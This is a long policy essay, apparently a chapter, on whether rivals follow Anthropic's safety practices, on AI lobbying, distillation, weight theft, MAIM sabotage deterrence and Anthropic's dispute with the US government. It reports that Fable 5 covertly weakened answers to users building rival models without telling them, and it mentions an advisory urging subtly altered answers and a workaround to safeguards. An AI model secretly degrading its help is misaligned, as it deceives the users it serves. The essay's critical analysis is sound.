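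Competitors have adopted technical methods more readily. In October 2023 Anthropic researchers used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to split the internal activity of a small language model into thousands of recognisable concepts. They applied it to a commercial Claude model in May 2024. OpenAI published its own version for GPT-4 that June, and Google DeepMind released a large set of these tools for its open models in July. Both companies copied the method and improved on it. University researchers had developed the same technique independently in 2023, so it would have spread without Anthropic, but probably with less funding. It was easy for companies to adopt because it did not delay any product. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers argue that "detection is not prevention" and doubt how much this kind of work protects anyone.

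A competitor can also adopt a safety method without prioritizing safety. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model judges and revises answers according to written principles, so that people need to label fewer harmful examples. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had used this approach in training its V3 model, and that the approach had improved the model's performance on open-ended questions. DeepSeek has not published a safety framework, and in 2026 the institute's reviewers gave the company an F.

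It's hard to say whether Anthropic or OpenAI followed the other in adopting filters against biological misuse. Anthropic described its filters, called constitutional classifiers, in early 2025 and turned them on for a leading model in May. OpenAI had put a monitor for biological requests on its o3 model in April. Both companies were testing for the same danger and had evidence that their models were approaching it, so each would quite likely have acted without the other.

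### How high is the top?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, had seven outside experts grade the main developers for the July 2026 edition of its index. They used 37 indicators in six areas and evidence up to 3 June. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the scores, on a scale where an A is worth 4. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, both Cs. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic led in five areas, but OpenAI overtook it in risk assessment by running a broader set of tests and working with more outside testers.

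The nearest rivals have closed part of the gap since the Future of Life Institute's first safety assessment in 2024. Anthropic got a C then, and the other five companies got D+ or lower, according to a forum post titled *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. A race to the top would produce this pattern, but new laws could have produced it too, and the institute has changed its panel and its list of companies. xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh between the two most recent editions, so any influence Anthropic has does not extend to every company.

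The grades are more useful for comparing companies than for judging how safe any of them is. The reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts, and at least one of them, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Still, no company got higher than a C- for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

Mowshowitz objects to the race to the top mainly because he thinks Anthropic's own standard is "woefully inadequate". He argues that by leading, Anthropic draws its competitors into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards that standard, and he doesn't think that is a good trade.

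The break-even calculation for acceleration depends heavily on how much risk Anthropic's practices remove. If the risk halves every 24 months and every competitor ends up matching Anthropic perfectly, the race to the top could make up for 24 months of acceleration if the practices remove half the risk, but less than four months if they remove only a tenth. Evidence that competitors follow Anthropic therefore can't settle the argument without evidence that the practices work against the most serious dangers. On that point, Amodei's confidence that good choices can make the risks "very small" is still a forecast.

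### "Shockingly hostile"

Competitors do not always see a safety measure as an example to follow. Anthropic stated in Fable 5's system card that the model would recognise requests for help with developing frontier language models and make its answers less effective, without telling the user. It cited the danger of recursive self-improvement. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But those organisations included people trying to build competing models.

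*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 10 June 2026) reported that researchers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the covert approach "shockingly hostile", according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, welcomed that but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals.

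The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Reece (2026), saw "a hard-nosed but understandable business decision" to cut off would-be competitors where Anthropic's supporters saw a regrettable safety decision. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) explains the business reasoning. Other companies can distil an expensive frontier model and sell something similar for less, so the developer profits from keeping its best model away from competitors, whatever it believes about safety. Thompson thinks Anthropic's beliefs about safety are sincere, and that they give the company licence to pursue its own interests aggressively.

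Thompson then went further, concluding that if Anthropic thinks only it should develop leading AI, and expects AI to do all economic work, its leaders effectively want "power over everything and everyone". That doesn't follow very well, since Anthropic has asked for laws that would let governments block its own models. But Thompson's narrower point about the limits is hard to answer. Anthropic restricted other people's use of Claude for AI research while continuing to use it to speed up its own. Making the restriction visible ended the deception but not the unequal treatment. An outside body applying one rule to everyone, including Anthropic's researchers, would be much better evidence of a safety motive.

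Critics often call Anthropic's support for regulation an attempt at regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules of an industry to suit oneself. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made this accusation in October 2025. The economic logic is sound, because a law requiring careful testing adds little burden for a company that already does it and more for its competitors. But SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they fall on established companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta rather than on the start-ups that capture usually hurts.

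### Lobbying and election money

The big developers have fought AI laws much harder when the laws would cost them more. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue the developers of very large models over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without quite endorsing it. The governor vetoed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires companies to disclose information. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers recommend that OpenAI and Google DeepMind make their positions on legislation match what their leaders say about safety.

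By the 2026 elections, campaign organisations had formed around the disagreement. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums), wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million by April. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors.

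A competing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million in two instalments to the network's non-profit arm, Public First Action, on condition that none of the money is used to influence elections (Anthropic, 2026). The condition may limit campaign spending less than it seems to, since a group that gets $40 million for public education can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) cites election records showing that Amodei also gave the network $1 million of his own money.

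The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so opponents of regulation gained little.

Leading the Future then spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. It spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, but she lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Public First's record was also mixed. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists a win in Colorado, where the network had spent $600,000 against the sitting congressman, and a defeat in Alabama for a candidate it had supported with $960,000 in the primary.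 In total, AI committees spent $79 million on 68 seats.

None of this shows that voters took Anthropic's side. Many were angry about AI in general, and on the same day they rejected data centres, which Anthropic needs as much as OpenAI does, in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But the results suggest that political spending is a poor way to scare politicians out of regulating AI. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and his competitors would probably agree.

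### Anthropic's leaked bill

In the same month, the safety advocates turned against Anthropic. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators themselves, as long as the payment did not depend on the findings.

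*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a court to block a model, and the block would last up to 45 days. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it was without any new law. He thought business interests seemed to have won out over safety.

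Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft as a first attempt to put the company's published proposals into legal language. He said the thresholds came straight from California law, that courts should guard against abuse of a power as great as halting a model, and that some members of Congress would not vote for any bill that left the states entirely free. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that losing control of an AI cannot be undone, so the government has to be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He also noted that the government would probably have no source of information inside the company except an evaluator the company had picked.

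Cimino has a point that if a government could easily block models, it could abuse that power to punish a company it dislikes, and Anthropic has more reason than most to worry about this. But that risk does not explain why the draft would have stopped states from going further. Overriding state law matters a great deal for the race to the top, because it would make the leader's standard a legal maximum rather than an example that others might exceed.

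After outside criticism, Anthropic backed down within days and promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not shield companies from lawsuits. He said in December that he had not read the draft himself and that his staff had gone beyond their task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. By then Congress had three stronger proposals before it, none of which overrode stricter state laws.

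### When a competitor copies, ignores or fights

A rough calculation brings these cases together. Let a safety practice cost a company $c$, and let a reputation for having it be worth $b$ in recruits, customers and goodwill. The company can also adopt the practice in name only, at no cost. Outsiders notice the difference with probability $v$, and then it gets no benefit. Finally, let $q$ be the probability that a law will soon force the company to adopt the real thing anyway. Real adoption is worth $b - c$ and adoption in name is worth $(1-v)b - qc$, so the real practice pays better when

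$$vb > (1-q)c$$

Suppose $b = 10$, $c = 4$ and $v = 0.2$. If there is no prospect of a law, the left side is 2 and the right side is 4, so the company copies only the label and expects to earn 8. If a law becomes 60% likely, the right side falls to 1.6, so the company adopts the real practice and earns 6. The threat of a law therefore lowers its earnings by 2, and it would pay up to that much to remove the threat. The same threat can produce both better safety frameworks and a well-funded campaign against regulation, as it did in 2025 and 2026.

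Suppose instead that outsiders notice half the time, so $v = 0.5$. The company then adopts the real practice without any law, because 5 is more than 4, and gains nothing from lobbying against one. Visibility can therefore partly replace a law without giving the company a reason to resist. Interpretability research spread easily because $c$ was small. Frameworks spread widely but with little substance, because few outsiders could tell a strong one from a weak one. Ignoring a practice altogether makes sense where $b$ is small too, which may be true of xAI and DeepSeek, whose customers don't seem to choose them for their caution.

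The calculation leaves out competition. Much of the downside of a precaution is the risk of falling behind competitors who don't take it, and a law that binds everyone removes that risk. A company might therefore sincerely support a rule that it would never follow alone. It might also support the rule in general but resist the version that could stop its own next model, which is roughly what Anthropic's critics thought they had caught it doing in October.

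## How rival states may respond

A foreign government can do more harm to a leading AI developer than a competing company can. In rough order of severity, it can copy the developer's models, steal them, cut off its supplies, sabotage its work or attack it openly. Copying is routine. The harshest measures are rare or hypothetical, but some strategists expect governments to use them if one country seems about to pull far ahead in AI.

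### Copying and the distillation dispute

A country's companies can distil a foreign model for little more than the price of using it, but they cannot reproduce the whole model this way, and they still need chips. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. The Chinese government encourages the technique, partly to make AI cheap enough for factories, but its documents contain no instruction to use it on American models.

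On 8 September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' joint advisory (2026), the companies extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

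China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. It called the accusation groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li add that the agencies provided no evidence. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that the ministry had already said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models.

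Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. The agencies list the American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. They include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, eight months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list can't be right as written. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot unveiled K3 in July, so the data probably affected only the last stages of training.

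The two sides disagree most about how much distillation has narrowed the gap between American and Chinese AI. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know how the Chinese developers work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic has published figures on distillation campaigns against Claude, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither those figures nor the advisory measures how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation.

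A lag of three to seven months is about what one would expect from either quick copying or good independent work, so its size can't settle which one explains it. A better test would be whether the lag grew after American companies managed to block distillation. Distillation also requires access to a model's answers, so a follower that relied on it alone would stay behind the models that its rivals keep to themselves.

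Anthropic refuses to sell to companies based in China, yet the agencies name Claude models among the sources for all six companies. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that researchers in China have also used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train military systems. Models trained on such outputs may lack the original models' safeguards. The agencies recommend, among other measures, that developers subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation. Three months earlier, critics had called Anthropic hostile for secretly weakening Fable 5's answers to people building rival models.

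### Stealing the weights

Theft, unlike distillation, would give a state the whole model at once. The state would risk exposure and perhaps sanctions, but that risk is small compared with the benefit of getting a model that cost billions of dollars to make.

RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the government, published the best-known study of the problem in 2024. Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues identified 38 ways an attacker might get hold of weights, and defined five levels of security by the strongest attacker each should stop. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs, and level 4 should stop most routine operations by the leading intelligence services. Level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations, which might have a thousand specialists and a billion dollars. Nevo and colleagues thought level 5 was out of reach at the time and that developers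 would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

High security is an awkward safety measure for a safety-focused developer because it restricts access to the weights, limits connections to other systems and slows research, yet customers hardly notice it. It also makes the developer more dependent on its own government, and the US government has called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not claim that the new measures would stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

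Wildeford and Delaney wrote in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. The clearest theft to reach a court involved confidential files about Google's AI computing systems rather than a model. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for copying the files while he was building a business in China. The lack of an equally clear case involving model weights doesn't show that they are safe, since an intelligence service that had stolen a model would try to keep the theft secret.

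One company's good security also does little for the world if its competitors are careless. If a state tries to steal from three equally advanced American companies and has a 50% chance of success with each, it has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one frontier model. If one company improves its security enough to cut the state's chance of stealing from it to 10%, the state's overall chance is still 77.5%.

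### Supplies, sabotage and open attack

A state can slow a rival without breaking into anything by restricting its supplies. The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and said on 16 November 2026 that it would tighten the limits again. These controls reduce American chipmakers' sales and give China a reason to make its own chips. They also encourage copying through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive when chips are scarce because a team can pay for one difficult answer and use it in training many times.

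China can restrict supplies too. It refines most of the world's rare earth metals, which chipmaking equipment needs, and in October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on them. It suspended the controls within weeks, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce. A country that cuts off foreign customers hurts its own industry and encourages those customers to buy elsewhere, so threatening to restrict supplies may be more useful than doing it.

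Sabotage would damage a training run or the equipment behind it, ideally without starting a war. The usual example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching uranium, so the operation gained some time but also showed other countries what such weapons could do.

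In March 2026 Iran openly bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The bombing shows that a government at war may treat commercial computing as a target. But Iran was already fighting, and starting a war over AI would be a much bigger step.

### When would a state act?

A simple threshold shows what a government has to weigh. It is only an illustration, because nobody can measure the quantities in it. Let $p$ be the chance, as the rival sees it, that the leader will come to dominate if left alone, and $p'$ the chance if the rival acts. $L$ is the loss the rival fears from being dominated, and $C$ is the cost of acting, including any retaliation. The rival acts if

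$$(p-p')L > C$$

With $p = 0.6$, $p' = 0.3$, $L = 100$ and $C = 20$, the benefit of acting is $(p - p')L = 30$. This exceeds $C$, so the rival acts. If the rival trusts the leader enough to lower $L$ to 60, the benefit falls to 18, which is less than $C$, so the rival holds back.

All four quantities are the rival's estimates, so the leader's benevolence makes no difference unless the rival believes in it. Suppose the rival expects to lose 100 under a hostile winner and 20 under a kind one, since even a kind winner would leave it without a say. If it thinks the two are equally likely, $L$ is 60. It holds back as long as it thinks a kind winner is at least 42% likely.

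A company's good intentions also matter only while the company is in control. If Beijing were 90% sure that Anthropic meant well, but saw only a 40% chance of the company staying independent of an American government it expected to be hostile, the chance of a well-intentioned winner would be 36%. In this example, China would act. A developer can therefore behave well and still alarm a foreign state because of the country it is in.

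A rival's decision to attack also depends on its less drastic options, such as theft. If stealing a model would already lower the leader's chance of dominating to 0.4, an attack that lowered it to 0.3 would gain the rival only another 10, which is less than it would lose by attacking. So a developer that makes theft impossible may make an attack more tempting. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing its rivals' best models or disrupting their work. But leaving weights unguarded to keep the peace would be a bad idea, because criminals could steal them too.

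On this reasoning, a state would gain little from attacking only the careful developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are so closely matched that stopping one of them would barely change the chance of American dominance. A foreign government that wanted to prevent that dominance would have to stop all three.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Could threats of sabotage keep the peace? Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that they could. They named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the balance in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because the victim could still destroy them. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals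 to disable the project first. The argument has four premises:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could overpower every other state, perhaps including those with nuclear weapons.
2. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would sooner sabotage the project than wait.
3. They are able to do so, because frontier AI depends on huge data centres, fragile supply chains and poorly guarded companies.
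4. The leading state knows all this, and will slow down or negotiate rather than lose its project or risk a war.

Hendrycks and his co-authors say that this is roughly the situation already, and that governments should make it more stable. They propose that states agree on which projects are unacceptable, respond in steps that begin with mild disruption, and build data centres far from cities. Their main candidate for an unacceptable project is a large fleet of AIs that designs its own successors without human researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this kind of recursive self-improvement is also central to Anthropic's business plan. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei's remark that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", which Chinese analysts can also read.

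In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60% likely that China would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then 60% likely that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. Lowering each of his guesses by ten percentage points gives 15%, and raising each by ten gives 39%. His figures also imply a 17% chance that China acts and the United States does not back down, which might start a war.

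#### Detection

A state can't disable a dangerous project it hasn't noticed. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies would mainly watch chips and data centres, whereas a breakthrough might come from a new algorithm. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them. False alarms are dangerous too, since Washington might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence.

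False alarms could easily outnumber true ones. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of making a bid in a given year, and intelligence services notice 90% of bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of years without a bid. Only 32% of alarms would then be correct. Arnold adds that each side may strike early because it expects the other to, even if neither is making a bid.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, self-improving AI takes months or years to reach superintelligence, long enough for others to notice. They say that poor information would be dangerous in a race to superintelligence with or without their proposals, and that inspections and regular talks would give states better information. But David Abecassis, who wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's critique *Refining MAIM* (2025), thinks the process might take only days or weeks.

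#### Attribution

Wildeford and Delaney also object that an advanced AI could imitate another country's methods, so a victim of sabotage might not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this doesn't matter, because MAIM relies on stopping a project, not on punishing an attacker. A developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back, no matter who might carry it out.

Anonymity works for that limited purpose but conflicts with the rest of the plan, which calls for early, mild sabotage to warn the leader that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack isn't a clear warning, because the leader might mistake it for a technical fault or blame the wrong country.

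#### Dispersed computing

Sabotage would achieve less if AI computing were spread across many places. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Developers could also learn to train a model across many small sites, or put the most important sites underground.

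Hendrycks and Khoja say that today's data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, and that protecting them would take time and money the leader needs for research. Delaney adds that an attacker might not have to destroy anything. If it could make the United States suspect that its own models were secretly compromised, the military might not dare to use them. These weaknesses make the threat of attack more credible now than it will be once the leader has had several years to prepare. A rival that sees those preparations may decide to act before they are complete.

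#### Escalation

The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to a nuclear war. In 2018 the first Trump administration suggested it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore think sabotage riskier than letting the United States win. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia and is ready to go to war on ambiguous evidence. They also doubted the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys.

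Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still be useful even if the leader refuses to give up, because the leader may choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack, or divert resources from research to protection. They also regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total dominance, which they consider the real aggression. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more even-handed, and argues that deterrence and an unrestrained race both raise the risk of escalation. It adds that deterrence may win time for safety research but probably won't last, because better chips and algorithms will keep making superintelligence easier to build.

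MAIM requires the leading AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage. China could sabotage American AI whether or not anyone recommended MAIM, but governments and companies can choose whether to leave their projects vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to observe the projects and interfere with them. That is roughly level 3 or 4 on RAND's scale. Delaney therefore advises people who prefer MAIM to an American race not to pursue level 5, but a developer that wants to keep its weights from every state can't follow that advice.

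Mazarr instead proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI, while making their societies and data centres harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, similarly puts resilience ahead of winning. Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving in many small, uneven steps, so that no single moment makes a country feel it must strike. Recursive self-improvement is the development most likely to prove him wrong.

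### RAND's forecast and the war games

Other RAND researchers have examined whether the race might lead to war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) listed the factors that make preventive war more likely and applied them to three scenarios in which AI radically changes the balance of power. They concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to stop a rival from getting one.

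The country in the lead is more likely to attack than its rivals are. This should worry a safety-focused developer more than the risk of being bombed by a foreign state, because its own government might use its models for the attack. Even if the founders never intended to stop other projects by force, they could have supplied the means to do it.

In his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark infers from the RAND work that telling leaders what AI may soon be able to do could increase the danger of a preventive attack, because an attack is more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. Safety-focused developers give such warnings more often than anyone else. A government that takes the warnings seriously will raise its estimates of $p$ and $L$ in the threshold above. Clark still finds it hard to accept that people should withhold this information from policymakers, and a government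 that learned it late might panic.

Researchers have also had people act out such a race, since no real one has ever reached its end. In a game called Intelligence Rising, usually four teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and the leading technology companies. They choose what to research and how to treat one another as AI advances over several simulated years. The organisers published their observations in 2024, after 43 games. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the companies generally raced each other, and they stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed progress but didn't stop it, and made the situation less stable.

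The games show that intelligent people can persuade themselves to attack, but not how often real governments would. Players suffer no real harm when they lose a war, and the organisers reported what they had noticed over the years, without a comparison group. Players may also race because they think that is the point of a game about an AI race.

In a different kind of exercise, RAND had participants play the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controlled. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that the participants needed above all to establish who or what was responsible. The scenario did not involve a race, but it supports the worry that officials who expect sabotage from a rival could mistake a runaway AI's attack for an act of war.

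### What happened with nuclear weapons

American leaders had a strong reason to attack the Soviet nuclear programme in the late 1940s. They had the only atomic bombs and knew they would soon lose that advantage. Some officials argued for war. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly proposed starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Truman administration disowned his speech. NSC-68, a secret policy paper from earlier that year, had already rejected the idea. It argued that bombing would not force the Soviet Union to surrender, that Soviet troops could still overrun much of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant. The Eisenhower administration reconsidered preventive war and rejected it in 1954.

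The debate returned when China was building its own bomb. President Kennedy was so alarmed that in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study the next year concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, and that an attack would only delay the programme anyway. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided to let China test its bomb, and the test took place a month later.

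Israel made the opposite decision about Iraq. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it had started operating. The United Nations Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, but Israel suffered little other punishment. People still disagree about whether the raid worked. Its defenders say that without it Saddam Hussein might have had a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using Iraqi sources, found that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without a firm plan. Afterwards Saddam began a much larger, secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after he had lost the war over Kuwait.

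These decisions fit the threshold fairly well. $C$ would have been enormous for an attack on the Soviet Union, which might have achieved only a delay. In the Chinese case, American officials decided that $L$ was smaller than Kennedy had feared. Israel faced one exposed building in a country with no nuclear weapons, so $C$ was low, and its leaders thought $L$ was close to national destruction. But it is easy to choose such values after the event, and the formula would have been little use beforehand to anyone who didn't know what those governments privately believed. The American decisions of 1945 to 1954 are more useful as a test of Burdette and Demelash's finding, because a state with a monopoly had the motive they describe and still did not attack.

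AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that could make an attack more or less likely. A country that gets the bomb second can still deter the country that got it first. If superintelligence gave the first state the power to disarm everyone else, coming second might be worthless, and $L$ would be far higher than it was for the Americans in 1949. A six-month delay would also matter more. It meant little in a nuclear programme that took a decade, but it would erase most of the seven-month lead over China that Epoch AI estimates.

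When Israel bombed Osirak, it destroyed a single reactor that Iraq could not duplicate, whereas an AI developer can keep copies of its weights in many places. The leading AI countries also have nuclear weapons, so bombing their data centres would be riskier. Those data centres serve hospitals, banks and foreign customers, possibly including the attacker's own companies, while a reactor has few uses. These differences make an open attack on an American developer unlikely, but they do little to discourage theft, which is less risky and leaves the data centres standing.

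## Conflict with the developer's own government

A developer probably needs its own government's help to keep foreign spies away from its model weights, but that government can also harm it more than most spies could. The government decides which companies its agencies buy from, who may see classified documents and which foreigners may use a product. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the American government can make a company fill national defence orders before its other customers' orders.

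A government may also come to see the developer as a competing authority. Governments claim the final say over war and policing. If soldiers and intelligence officers depend on a private company's AI, and the company sets rules for what that AI may do, the company shares that authority even if it doesn't want to.

In June 2026 the American government used its export powers against Anthropic. Thompson quotes the company's account of an order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The government's letter gave no details, but the company believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic considered the problem minor because other public models could find the same software flaws without a workaround.

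The clash did not surprise Thompson. He argued that if this model wasn't powerful enough to justify such a drastic order, the next one or the one after that would be. He also asked why Anthropic would fight a government that was doing what the company says it wants. One answer is that Anthropic has asked for laws, and an unexplained letter gives a company no standard to meet. By November, Anthropic had released a successor to the model, Fable 5.2.

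### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic and the Pentagon were partners before their dispute. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it reached an agreement with the Department of War worth up to $200 million. The agreement already allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks targets and attacks them without a person deciding.

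In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows practices that existing law was not written to address. He had a point, because American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records for millions of people. The main American rule on human judgement in autonomous weapons is a department policy, which a secretary could change.

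The Pentagon has said that it doesn't intend to use AI in either way, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). It still objected to a supplier ruling out missions that the law permits. An officer under attack could hardly wait for a call to Anthropic, but Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei for the Pentagon, said that at a December 2025 meeting the company's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception.

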